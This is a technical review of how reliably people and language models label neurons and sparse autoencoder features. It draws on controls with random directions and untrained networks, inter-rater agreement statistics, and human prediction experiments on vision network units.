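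The 14% for random sentences understates how easily one person finds a pattern, because it counts only the sets where both annotators found one. Most labels come from a single rater. The annotators found a pattern in 19 of their 58 individual judgements of random sets (33%), and these patterns typically covered half the sentences. The two annotators agreed on these sets only slightly more often than chance would predict. Some of the patterns may have been real coincidences, as Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest, because a corpus with a narrow range of subjects will sometimes supply several similar sentences in a random ten.

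Across the four corpora, annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron, after the researchers merged descriptions that meant the same thing. Differences between corpora don't fully explain this average, because an annotator could record several patterns in one set. Both annotators found patterns in all 14 neuron sets from the two Wikipedia corpora, but in only three of the six sets from novels.

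The annotators were members of the research team. Blinding protected the comparison between the three kinds of set, but other people might find more or fewer patterns.

### Why almost any direction produces a pattern

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. One is that each corpus covers only a narrow range of English. When they mapped the sentences using BERT's 768 numbers, the four corpora formed separate clusters, and a simple classifier could usually identify a sentence's corpus from those numbers. So the sentence furthest along a given direction is in a different part of the map for each corpus.

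This explains why the pattern changes. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the existence of a pattern to local clustering. BERT gives similar sentences similar numbers, so the sentence furthest along any direction tends to have similar sentences close behind it. In the same way, the ten northernmost households in a country would probably include several families from one village. Those families might share a dialect and a trade because they live near each other, even though latitude measures neither.

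To test this, the researchers measured how similar a direction's top sentences were to one another, and how similar each was to its ten nearest neighbours in the corpus. If a pattern comes from clustering, the two sets of similarities should overlap. The overlap averaged 0.026 for directions where annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 for the rest, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.0004). Bolukbasi and colleagues conclude that the patterns come mainly from clustering. However, both overlaps are small, and in two of the four corpora the difference was not statistically significant. The test is therefore stronger evidence that clustering contributes to the patterns than that it is their main cause.

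A few odd sentences also appeared in the top ten for many neurons. In the Quora corpus, the 1% of sentences furthest from the others filled 48% of all top-ten places. One question, about what Snoop Dogg meant by "lolos", was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons. But these outliers don't fully explain the illusion, which persisted after the researchers removed the most distant 10% of sentences.

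The third cause is annotator error. Six people took part, and their individual averages ranged from 0.56 to 1.6 reported patterns per direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues suspect that some patterns came from an annotator's "(overactive) imagination".

### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways BERT could represent a concept such as mathematics. If the concept is global, sentences about mathematics become more common along one direction from any starting point. If it is dataset-level, the direction works only in the part of the space that one corpus occupies. If it is local, sentences about mathematics form a cluster, but no direction leads steadily towards more of them.

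A label such as "mathematics" implies that the concept is global. A rater who reads ten top sentences from one corpus cannot tell which of the three produced the pattern.

The researchers looked for global concepts by counting words instead of reading sentences. For each neuron, they divided a corpus into five bands by activation and checked whether each of 915 common tokens became steadily more or less frequent across the bands. In a single corpus, between 23% and 30% of neuron-token pairs passed this test, against 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% passed in all four corpora. In 1.6% of pairs, the frequency changed in the same direction in every corpus, which is about 25 times the rate expected if the results in the four corpora were independent.

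BERT therefore seems to have some directions with a stable meaning, though people would struggle to find them by reading top sentences. The tokens that most often passed were quotation marks and words like "can", "is", "that" and "if". A rater who sees three questions about pop songs is unlikely to identify "if" as the common feature. Bolukbasi and colleagues also point out that a direction may combine several global concepts. If it combined ten, each of the top ten sentences could illustrate a different one. A rater would then see no pattern and wrongly call the direction uninterpretable.

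They recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets. Their evidence comes from one model's summary of whole sentences at its last layer, and they examined two earlier layers only informally.

### Features of networks that have learned nothing

A random direction in BERT still belongs to a trained network, which has learned to put similar sentences close together. A stricter control removes the training as well. Bricken and colleagues did this by shuffling the numbers inside each of their small model's weight matrices and training an SAE on the result. Many of the new features fired on a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". Others fired on apparently arbitrary parts of code or other recognisable kinds of text, and the researchers could not find interpretations for these that made much sense. They concluded that training had given the original model a richer structure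 than the text alone could supply. However, they knew which model they were examining, and the model had only one layer.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) repeated the idea with Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the ordinary models and on three untrained versions of each. The first was the model before training. In the second, they replaced every weight with random numbers with the same average and spread as the trained ones. The third was the same as the second but kept the trained embeddings, the table that gives each token its starting list of numbers. They also made a noise control by feeding the trained model new random numbers for every token, so a repeated word started from different numbers each time.

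The researchers sampled 100 features from each SAE. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote a label for each feature from its top examples. In a fuzzing test, the same model then used the label to judge whether the feature fires on the marked words in a passage. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

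In the largest model, the scores for the trained and untrained versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. The gap between trained and untrained versions was wider in the smallest models, which fits what Bricken and colleagues found. For some of the models, Heap and colleagues also trained the SAEs on ten times as much text and got similar results.

The untrained networks' features help explain this. One fired on "Stark", and its top examples mentioned the city of Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions and the film character Tony Stark. Another fired on "trainers", which meant tennis coaches in one passage, medical simulators in another and running shoes in a third. A label that named only the word would be accurate in both cases.

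A network can produce such features without learning anything. Suppose the starting numbers for a piece of text are x = Dz, where z is a long list of mostly zeros that records which tokens are present, and D holds a direction for each token. A layer with random weights W turns this into Wx = (WD)z. The directions change but z stays the same, so an SAE can recover z much as it could before. Real networks also contain steps that are not simple multiplications. In experiments on small artificial examples, Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks preserve this sparse structure and may add to it, but they leave open which effect matters more. The noise control destroys the structure at the start because it gives a token new numbers each time it appears, so the token has no fixed direction.

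Trained and untrained models did differ in the variety of tokens on which a feature fired. Heap and colleagues measured this by entropy, which is low when nearly all of a feature's activation falls on one token and high when it is spread over many. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers. In untrained models, features still fired on only one or a few tokens at every depth, and those that fired on more varied tokens tended to score worse. Only the trained model had features that fired on many different tokens and still scored well. For example, a feature in the middle of the largest model scored 0.957 with a label about numbers used as identifiers. Its top examples were street addresses in Austria, Switzerland and Italy.

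Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score is not enough to show that an SAE has found something the model learned. They do not conclude that SAEs fail on trained models.

The machine-written labels for the untrained networks were often poor. For a feature whose strongest examples repeated the word "Stark", the language model's label described people or entities with authority over something. A person would probably have noticed the repeated word at once, so human raters might find the features of an untrained network even easier to label than these scores suggest.

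### SAEs with random parts

Researchers can also keep the trained network and remove some of the learning from the SAE. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and trained four kinds of SAE on them. All four reconstructed the activations fairly well, accounting for 71% of the variance. But three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all from among the most common, and the fourth recovered 43%.

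They then trained SAEs on two real language models, Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3 8B, with some parts of the SAEs fixed at random values. The first baseline had a frozen decoder, so the features' directions were random and could not change. The second had a "soft-frozen" decoder, in which each direction could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The third had a frozen encoder, so each feature had a random firing pattern and training could adjust only its threshold.

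For each SAE trained on Gemma, GPT-4o-mini labelled 200 features from up to 15 top examples each. It then used each label to predict which of 100 passages made that feature fire. Half of the passages did, so guessing would score 0.5. Korznikov and colleagues give summary scores of 0.87 for their baselines and 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7.

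A rater reads the passages on which a feature fires, and the encoder determines which passages those are. The frozen and soft-frozen decoders were both paired with an encoder that could learn freely, so their high scores don't show that features with random firing patterns are easy to label. The frozen encoder is much closer to the random directions in the BERT study, and most of its features did badly.

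The soft-frozen decoder also had more room to learn than its name suggests. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In the 2,304-dimensional space of Gemma 2 2B, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02 in absolute value, so 0.6 is a strong alignment. A direction can therefore move much closer to a true feature, even though Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that the feature itself has almost no chance of lying within the permitted range of any starting point. They also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, and performance on two other tests fell only modestly, but they give no label scores for that version.

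The first of those tests measured how well a single feature identifies a concept, such as the sentiment of a review. The second measured how well an edit to the features changes one fact without disturbing others. The baselines scored 0.69 on the first test and 0.73 on the second, while fully trained SAEs scored 0.72 on both. Across three repetitions, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on the first test and 20 of 30 on the second, so training usually helped. The label scores come from a single run with no such comparison. Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

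Even the frozen encoder's 30% is a problem for anyone who picks striking features from a long list. Each Gemma SAE had 73,728 features, so 30% would be about 22,000 features with random firing patterns and passable labels. The best-scoring features in the constrained SAEs had labels such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

### What a failed control leaves standing

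One reply to these results is that a pattern found in a random direction or an untrained network can be a real property of the text. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) argues more generally that an explanation of an untrained model can contain information but should change when the model does. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) notes that when researchers randomise only the later layers of an image network, some statistics of its activity barely change, so its explanations should stay partly the same.

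This reply is right about the labels themselves. "The word 'Stark'" could have almost perfect precision and recall for a feature of an untrained network, even though the network has learned nothing about Stark. But researchers usually label features to find out what a model has learned, and a correct description of when a feature fires isn't enough to show that. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests several controls for checking whether a feature reflects learning, such as randomising one block of the network, rotating its internal numbers at random, or using a copy from partway through training. It also warns that beating a random network is a weak test.

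Another reply is that SAE features are sparse, whereas a BERT neuron has some value for every sentence, so its top ten are just the extreme end of a continuous range. An Alignment Forum post, *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, tested whether sparsity alone makes features easier to explain. GPT-4 wrote labels for features in the smallest Pythia model, and GPT-3.5 used them to predict activations. The learned features scored higher than both neurons and random directions. Adding a cut-off that made random directions inactive most of the time had no noticeable effect on their scores. When the researchers removed the cut-off from the learned features, those features still scored higher. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) also scored labels on randomly chosen passages, to check that high scores did not depend on the passages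 with the strongest activations.

The learned directions therefore seem to contain something that random ones lack, at least in that model. But sparsity doesn't protect against misleading labels from a narrow corpus, so Bolukbasi and colleagues' advice to check several datasets applies to SAE features too.

A failed control also shows only that a score or a rater's impression is weak evidence for a label. The label may still be right. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often people find patterns in the real material than in the control. In the BERT study, two annotators agreed on a pattern in 80% of neuron sets and 14% of random sets, a ratio of almost 6 to 1. For a single annotator the ratio was about 2.6 to 1. At either ratio, finding a pattern is reasonable evidence that the ten sentences have something in common. Between neurons and random directions the ratio was roughly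 1 to 1, so finding a pattern is not evidence that the neuron is special. A failed control doesn't affect other evidence for a label. For example, Templeton and colleagues' bridge feature fired on text about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, which is hard to explain as a response to a single token.

Little is known about how human raters would do on the newer controls. Heap and colleagues and Korznikov and colleagues used language models to do the scoring. Bricken and colleagues read the features of their shuffled model themselves, but not blind. Evidence from image models suggests that people can be fooled. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) describes networks that memorised randomly shuffled labels for their training images and did no better than chance on new ones. One popular saliency method still highlighted parts of the image that looked plausible to a casual viewer.

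Researchers could measure how often their own raters find patterns in control sets by mixing these sets into the ordinary labelling queue. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* proposes a related safeguard for a financial forecasting network, comparing the effect of each chosen feature with that of random features from the same SAE. If a human rater finds patterns in 84% of real sets and 33% of sets of random sentences, as the average annotator in the BERT study did, and never misses a real pattern, then the share of real sets with a pattern beyond coincidence is (0.84 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 76%. Using random directions as the control instead would reduce that share to zero.

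## How far raters agree on the same feature

When two people independently label the same feature and their labels lead to different predictions, at least one label is wrong. Having a second person repeat some of the work takes little effort and can reveal such errors, but many studies of features have relied on a single judgement of each feature. Where researchers have measured agreement, they have mostly asked people to judge finished descriptions, which is easier than writing a label from scratch.

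### One judgement per feature

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) sampled 160 of the 65,536 neurons in a 16-layer language model. For each neuron, one graduate student in natural language processing read the 25 sentence openings that activated it most. The student described every pattern that occurred in at least three of the openings and classed it as "shallow", such as a repeated last word, or "semantic", such as a shared topic. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. These patterns covered 65% to 80% of the sentence openings.

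Geva and colleagues required a pattern to appear in at least three examples because they thought random sentences would seldom share one that often. The later BERT study used the same minimum, and its individual annotators found a pattern in a third of the sets of ten random sentences. A pattern is easier to find in three of 25 examples than in three of ten, so it is less impressive that every neuron in Geva and colleagues' study had one. A second reader could have shown which of the patterns, an average of 3.6 per neuron, another person would also notice.

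Agreement would probably have depended on the kind of pattern. Anyone can check that a neuron's examples end with the word "substitutes". Seeing a "part of" relation in both a sentence about a woman joining a team and one about *Toy Story* appearing in a list of films takes more interpretation. The students reported more semantic patterns in the upper layers, and a test without raters supported this. When Geva and colleagues removed the last word from the top examples of 1,600 neurons, the activations changed less in the upper layers.

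Rajamanoharan and colleagues used more raters, but still only one for each feature. Five people judged 150 features from SAEs trained on one language model, and seven judged 192 from SAEs trained on another. To test whether a new type of SAE gave more interpretable features than the standard type, the researchers had each rater judge features of both types from the same part of the model, so that a strict rater would lower both scores. On a scale where "no" is 0, "maybe" is 1 and "yes" is 2, the new type averaged 0.13 higher (90% confidence interval 0 to 0.26).

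This design suits that question. Features differ, so 342 ratings give a more precise average when they cover 342 features than when they cover 171 features twice. But the design doesn't show how often a second rater would have said "no" where the first said "yes", which matters to someone who wants to use one particular label.

Google DeepMind researchers later ran a similar exercise with five raters and 81 SAEs, and showed the raters examples from the full range of activations. They collected five ratings for each SAE, 405 in all. They don't make clear whether the five raters saw the same feature from each SAE or five different ones, and they report no measure of agreement.

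Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied attention layers, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. Two of them collectively rated 30 random features from each sparse autoencoder. They set a fairly high bar for calling a feature interpretable, such as a clear pattern in all of the top 20 examples and throughout a random selection of weaker ones. In the language model GPT-2 Small, they rated an average of 80% of features interpretable, ranging from 60% to 97% across the 12 layers. They published one verdict per feature, whether they discussed every feature or divided the list between them.

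For the layer with 60%, the 95% confidence interval runs from 41% to 77%. The interval accounts for chance in which 30 features were sampled, but not for mistakes in judging them. Kissane and colleagues expect mistakes in both directions. A rater may be too confident about a feature that responds to several unrelated things, or miss an abstract pattern that is hard to see on a dashboard.

When raters accept some uninterpretable features and reject some interpretable ones, the mistakes partly cancel in the overall percentage. Suppose, for illustration, that raters accept 30% of uninterpretable features and miss 10% of interpretable ones. If they reported that 80% of features were interpretable, the true figure would be (0.80 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), or 83%. The total would be nearly right, but about 13 of every 100 verdicts would be wrong. If the raters missed nothing but still accepted 30%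 of the uninterpretable features, the true figure would be 71%. Independent ratings from a second person would give some idea of how large these errors are.

### When 82% agreement is no better than chance

Bolukbasi and colleagues gave each set of ten sentences in their BERT study to two annotators, so their counts are enough to calculate kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance.

| Source of the ten sentences | Both found a pattern | Neither did | Only one did | Raw agreement | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
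|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top for a neuron | 20 | 3 | 2 | 92% | 73% | 0.70 to 0.71 |
| Top for a random direction | 27 | 0 | 6 | 82% | 82% to 83% | −0.10 to 0 |
| Drawn at random | 4 | 14 | 11 | 62% | 49% to 56% | 0.14 to 0.26 |

Kappa is given as a range because the counts don't show which annotator found the pattern when only one did. The lower figures assume that each annotator found it in about half of these cases, which is the more natural assumption because the pairs came from a group of six people.

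For random directions, the annotators reported a pattern in 60 of their 66 judgements. Two people who said "yes" that often without reading anything would agree on about 83% of the sets, or (60/66)² + (6/66)². The annotators agreed on 82%, always on "yes".

With kappa near zero, the study gives no evidence that annotators could tell random directions with a pattern from those without one, but it doesn't show that they were guessing. If every random direction produced a real pattern and one annotator occasionally overlooked it, kappa would still be about zero, because there would be no patternless sets for them to agree about.

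These figures also don't establish that people agree more about neurons than about random directions. If the annotators had disagreed on one of the three neuron sets in which neither found a pattern, kappa would have fallen from 0.70 to 0.50. If both had answered "no" for one of the six random directions they disagreed on, kappa would have risen from −0.10 to 0.20.

Kappa also depends on the mix of sets being rated. Across all 87 sets it is about 0.48, higher than for random directions or random sentences alone. Many of the 87 sets have an obvious pattern and many don't, so the annotators had more chance to show that they could tell them apart. A kappa from one study therefore may not hold for another with a different mix of features.

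### Two researchers and 40 features

In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that writes a three-part interpretation of an SAE feature: the inputs that activate it, the words that become more likely when researchers amplify it, and the relation between the two. Two researchers with experience of SAEs then judged the interpretations of 40 features, without seeing each other's answers or the system's scores.

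The researchers rated how plausible the explanation of the relation was, from 1 to 5. If 4 or 5 counts as a pass, they agreed on 37 of the 40 features (92.5%), with a kappa of 0.826. They also sorted the relations into three categories:

- **Equivalent**, in which the feature promotes the concept it responds to. One feature responds to construction materials and promotes "mortar" and "limestone".
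- **Shift**, in which it promotes a different but related concept. One feature responds to tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu and Puglia.
- **Break**, in which the evidence supports no connection. One feature responds to the word "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry".

The raters agreed on the category for only 28 of the 40 features (70%), with a kappa of 0.576. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence intervals for raw agreement are wide, at about 80% to 98% for the pass decision and 53% to 83% for the category.

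Raw agreement on the pass decision was almost the same as for the neurons in the BERT study, but kappa was higher. The kappa formula can be rearranged to show why:

chance agreement = (observed agreement − kappa) / (1 − kappa)

The two researchers would have agreed by chance about 57% of the time, against 73% for the BERT neurons, because they divided their answers more evenly between pass and fail. Liu and colleagues deliberately chose features with low, middle and high scores, which helps produce an even split. If each researcher had passed 90% of the features, the same raw agreement would have given a kappa of about 0.58. The kappa of 0.826 is good evidence that two specialists can tell clearly good interpretations from clearly bad ones, but agreement beyond chance might be lower on an ordinary sample in which most interpretations are decent.

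For the three categories, the same calculation gives a chance agreement of about 29%. Two people who use three categories in the same proportions have a chance agreement of at least one third, so these researchers must have used them in different proportions. They may have drawn the boundary between Equivalent and Shift in different places. Clearer definitions could reduce that kind of disagreement, but would do little to help a rater who had misread the evidence.

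The boundary affects one of the study's main findings. Liu and colleagues report that 70.7% of 215 features with well-supported descriptions were Shift or Break, and conclude that a description of what activates a feature often misses the feature's effect on the output. They classified the features with help from a language model and reviewed the results themselves. Two specialists disagreed about the category of three features in ten, so the exact percentage depends partly on who classifies them.

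In both tasks, the two researchers read the same finished interpretation instead of writing their own labels, so some of their agreement may have come from its wording. They also rated how well the description of the activating inputs fitted the evidence, which is closer to judging an ordinary feature label. Liu and colleagues report no agreement figure for that rating.

### Ratings within one point

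An agreement figure can look encouraging even when raters agree little more than they would by chance. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a language model uses stored statistics to answer questions about the parts of a neural network, such as what a given unit responds to. For each of two image networks, nine people ranging from beginners to experts scored the answers from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, including correctness, usefulness and coherence.

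On average, two evaluators' scores differed by at most one point 78% of the time for one network and 76% for the other, and matched exactly 32% of the time for both. The intraclass correlation for a single rater averaged 0.066 and 0.060, so about 6% of the variation in scores came from real differences between the answers. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance among more than two raters, was just below zero.

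Chouman and colleagues regard the agreement within one point as strong in practice, but the average score was about 4, which leaves little room for large differences. Evaluators who ignored the answers and gave a 5 in 35% of cases, a 4 in 38%, a 3 in 20% and a 2 in 7% would also average 4.0. Two of them would match exactly 31% of the time and come within one point 76% of the time, almost the same as the real evaluators.

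The researchers attribute the low correlations to experts being stricter than beginners. Experts scored the answers lower, by 0.41 points for one network and 0.65 for the other. But if the scores were spread roughly as in the imaginary example, the differences between beginners, intermediates and experts would account for only about 4% of the variance for one network and 9% for the other, and removing them would hardly change the intraclass correlation. Strictness may also have varied among people with the same level of expertise, which the group averages would not show.

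Another possible explanation is that the answers were all about equally good, since the same system wrote them from the same kind of statistics. If every answer deserved a 4, all the variation in scores would be noise, and even careful evaluators would have an intraclass correlation near zero. The study is therefore weak evidence about whether people could agree on which labels in a varied set are good. Its evaluators also were not reading top examples.

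Averaging several people's scores reduces the noise. If r is the intraclass correlation for one rater, the reliability of the average of k raters is

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.066 and nine raters, the formula gives 0.39, close to the 0.38 that Chouman and colleagues report. Reaching 0.8 would take about 57 raters at that r, but only three if r were 0.6. A researcher who has two or three people score a small pilot sample can use the formula to decide how many raters the main study needs.

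### Agreement on wording

Raters who write labels can disagree in many more ways than raters who only score them. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) collected about 60,000 labels for about 20,000 neurons in seven image networks. Three crowd workers described each neuron. They saw the 15 images that activated it most, with the active regions marked, and wrote what those regions had in common. The workers had good records on earlier tasks and had passed a short qualification test.

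Hernandez and colleagues used the descriptions to train MILAN, a system that labels neurons automatically, and warned that the human descriptions might be noisy. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) calls them largely unreliable for judging other labels. It compared labels from three automated systems with the human descriptions of neurons in one of the networks, using software that scores text similarity. Labelling every neuron "depictions" scored higher than any of the three systems.

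This could happen if the workers disagreed. Suppose three people describe a neuron as "dog faces", "cupcakes" and "round brown objects". A specific label can closely match one of these descriptions but will be far from the others, while a vague word may be moderately close to all three. The similarity scores could also be the cause, since they may favour short, general words even when the people agree. The "depictions" result is therefore a good reason not to use this comparison to rank labelling systems, but it is weaker evidence about how far the workers agreed.

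Even a reader may struggle to tell whether two descriptions agree. One person in the MILAN dataset described a neuron as responding to "yellow and green animals, food, instruments, and objects". If someone else had written "yellow things", the two would agree about yellow but not about how much else the neuron responds to.

Researchers could compare two labels by the inputs they match instead of by their wording. They could have other people mark which of a few hundred new inputs match each label, then calculate kappa between the two sets of marks. "Idioms" and "stock figurative phrases" share no words but would match many of the same passages. "The word stop" and "stop after don't" look similar, but the first matches many passages that the second excludes. The researchers could then run the inputs that match only one label through the network to see which label is right.

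It is simpler to ask people whether an existing label fits. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, evaluated the labels that their automated system wrote for 500 randomly chosen neurons in image networks, and found that the labels were a good match for 65.5% of the neurons on average. This average doesn't show how often raters agreed. If two raters each accepted 65.5% of the labels, they could have agreed on anywhere from 31% to 100% of them, depending on how many of the same labels they accepted. Publishing each rater's answers, or at least the number of labels on which they differed, would show the actual rate of agreement.

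### Agreement and accuracy

Raters can agree that a pattern exists without agreeing on what it is. The BERT counts record whether both annotators found a pattern in a set of sentences, not whether they found the same one. Two raters can also write the same label and both be wrong.

When each question has one right answer, disagreement between raters limits their average accuracy. Liu and colleagues' two researchers chose different categories for 12 of 40 features. At most one of them was right about each of those 12, so even if both were right about the other 28, their average accuracy was at most 85% (68 of 80 labels). Agreement doesn't guarantee a minimum accuracy, because two people can make the same mistake.

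Two raters can agree equally often whether each is right about 90% of the features or only 50%. Suppose they label 100 features and agree on 81. If they make their mistakes independently and never choose the same wrong label, each is right 90% of the time, since 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Now suppose that the top examples for 40 of the features are misleading, and that both raters give each of those features the same wrong label. To reach 81 agreements they need to agree on 41 of the other 60, which would happen if each labeled about 83% of those correctly. Each rater would then label only about 50 of the 100 features correctly.

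Two raters who see the same top examples are likely to make the same mistakes. In the earlier invented bridge example, any number of careful raters could read the top 20 passages and agree on a label that misses about 70% of the firings. With a real neuron, BERT's neuron 221, two people reading its top sentences from Quora might well agree on the label "song titles", while two people reading its top sentences from Wikipedia might agree on "dates".

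Researchers could test whether a label depends on a particular selection of examples by giving each rater a separate random sample of the feature's firings, preferably from several datasets. Adding more raters who see the same examples would not test this. If raters with different samples still agree, the label doesn't depend on one selection. The agreement rate would probably be lower, because some of the differences between labels would now come from the passages each rater read. Researchers could separate these from differences in the raters' judgment by giving some pairs of raters the same sample and other pairs different samples.

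Showing raters different samples of the text that activates a feature would still not reveal that a label is too broad, so they would also need to see passages that match the label but don't activate the feature.

The most direct way to check raters' labels is to use neurons whose meaning is known in advance. Oikarinen and Weng tested their automated labels on the last layer of image classifiers, where each neuron corresponds to a class such as "sea lion". Researchers could show human raters the top images for these neurons, hide the class names, and measure how often the raters agree with each other and how often they are right. The results might overstate how reliable raters are in general, because an ordinary class is easier to name than whatever a neuron in a middle layer responds to. The class name is also only what the designers trained the neuron to detect, so if a sea lion neuron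 also responds to wet rocks, a rater who writes "sea lions on rocks" may have described it better than the class name does.

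## Experiments on how well people predict a feature's activations

Researchers can get firmer evidence than agreement between raters by asking people to predict how a feature will respond to new inputs, then running those inputs through the network. In most of these experiments, a person studies a few examples, then chooses between two or more new inputs. Each answer is right or wrong, and the researchers know how often guessing would be correct.

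### Choosing between two images

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested people's predictions about GoogLeNet, a network that classifies photographs. Each unit in the study was a channel, a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of an image. A channel's activation was the average over its neurons.

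A participant saw nine images on one side of the screen that activated a unit very strongly, and nine on the other side that activated it very weakly. Two new photographs appeared between them, one from each end of the unit's activation range. The participant chose the one that seemed likely to activate the unit strongly, then saw the right answer. In this task, called a two-alternative forced choice, guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

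In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly 92% of the time when the examples were real photographs and 82% when they were synthetic images made by feature visualisation. Without any examples, their accuracy was close to chance. In a second experiment, 23 people scored 91% with photographs and 72% with synthetic images. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs only as a simple baseline for judging the synthetic images. Their results support reading real top examples, at least for predicting a unit's extreme activations.

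The second experiment compared lay people with experts, who had experience with feature visualisation or at least knew this type of network. The two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly (p = 0.44), but with so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. The task was to match pictures, so the result doesn't show whether experts write better labels.

Participants did better with more examples. Accuracy with photographs was 73% when they saw a single strong example, and 91% when they saw nine strong and nine weak ones. Three participants said the weak examples were important to their decisions, but someone who labels a feature from its top examples alone has no weak ones to compare them with.

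The 92% is roughly an upper bound, because Borowski and colleagues designed the task to get the best performance possible. Participants only had to tell the images that activate a unit most from those that activate it least. A participant who thinks a unit responds to dogs, when it actually responds to fur, will still choose correctly between a photograph of a dog and one of a bridge.

### Covering part of an image

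Researchers can test whether people know if a unit responds to fur or to dogs by changing one part of an image and leaving the rest alone. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) used this approach in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a plain square covering a different area. One square was placed where it left the activation lowest, and the other where it left the activation highest. Participants chose the copy they thought would activate the unit more. Both copies showed the same scene, so a rough idea of the unit's subject was seldom enough to choose correctly.

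The researchers recruited 323 crowd workers and showed different groups different kinds of examples. Accuracy was 68% with synthetic images and 66% to 67% with photographs and other alternatives. It was still 60% with no examples, because people can often guess which part of a picture matters. Always choosing the copy with the main object uncovered was right 63% of the time, as was always choosing the copy whose square hid the less varied area.

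The examples therefore helped only a little. If participants worked out the answer from the examples in a fraction k of trials, and otherwise did as well as people without examples, their accuracy would be k + (1 − k) × 0.60. An accuracy of 68% gives k = 0.20, or one trial in five. Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason the examples helped so little, since two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowd workers. Pairs of participants also often disagreed about individual trials, with an average kappa of at most 0.40.

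Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, repeated the test with 174 participants and units from the output layers of three networks. Participants did not predict significantly better with synthetic images from the older method than with no images, but images from a new method did help. The units of the vision transformer, the most recent of the three designs, were the hardest to predict. Poor predictions can therefore come from how researchers display a unit as well as from the unit itself.

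### Images just below the top

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the choice between two different photographs on a much larger scale. They collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine networks, and 76,000 of these responses passed their quality checks. With photographs as examples, people chose correctly about 80% of the time for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to predict than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old.

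In this main experiment, the strong examples came from a unit's top 180 images in the training set of ImageNet, a standard image collection, and the strong test image came from the next 20. The training set has about 1.28 million photographs, so all these images were in the top 0.02%. For two of the networks, the researchers then made the test harder by keeping the same examples but choosing test images with less extreme activations, at the unit's 99th, 95th or 85th percentile.

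Accuracy fell steeply at the first step, and with synthetic examples it was already close to chance. An image at the 99th percentile activates the unit more strongly than 99% of photographs do, but about 12,800 photographs activate it even more strongly. Participants who had learned to recognise the top 200 evidently knew much less about the rest of the top 1%.

The size of the fall also varied between units and had little to do with how easy a unit was to predict at the extremes. Choosing units with the most recognisable top images is therefore not a reliable way to find units that people understand at lower activations.

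Zimmermann and colleagues checked whether a unit's very strongest images form a separate group, unlike anything below them, which could make the harder test unfair. They found that the number of images tapered off smoothly as activation rose, without a separate peak at the top. This makes a sudden change of subject less likely, but a gradual one is still possible. The invented bridge feature from earlier in the report could have a smooth histogram even if the share of passages about the bridge fell steadily as activation decreased.

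Some of the fall may also occur because the difference between the test images' activations shrinks as the images become less extreme, which makes the choice harder even for someone with the right idea of the unit. Either explanation is a problem for labels based on top images, since people use labels to predict ordinary activations as well as extreme ones. The evidence is limited to two versions of one network design, ResNet-50, trained in different ways.

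### Right answers by elimination

Even the easy version of the task may overstate how well people understand a unit. If the weak examples all show corn and one of the two new photographs shows corn, a participant can choose the other photograph without knowing what the unit responds to.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much the weak examples help on their own. They replaced the strong examples with images from the exact middle of the unit's ranking, which carry little or no information about what activates it strongly. Participants should have fallen to chance (50%), but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32, both significantly higher.

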